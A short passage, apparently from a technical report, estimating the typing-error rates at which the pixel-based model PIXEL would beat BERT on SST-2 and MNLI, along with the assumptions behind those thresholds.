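The result also depends on how much labeled data the developer has. With the full training sets, Rust and colleagues' PIXEL was only 3.0 points behind BERT on SST-2 and 5.9 behind on MNLI. If each model lost the same percentage of its accuracy to typing errors as in the 2026 test, the thresholds at c = 1 would be about 19% for SST-2 and 41% for MNLI. Nobody has tested whether these percentage losses would stay the same.

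These thresholds also assume that PIXEL has trained successfully, that no spellchecker or other repair step comes before BERT, and that errors occur at random rather than where an attacker would put them.
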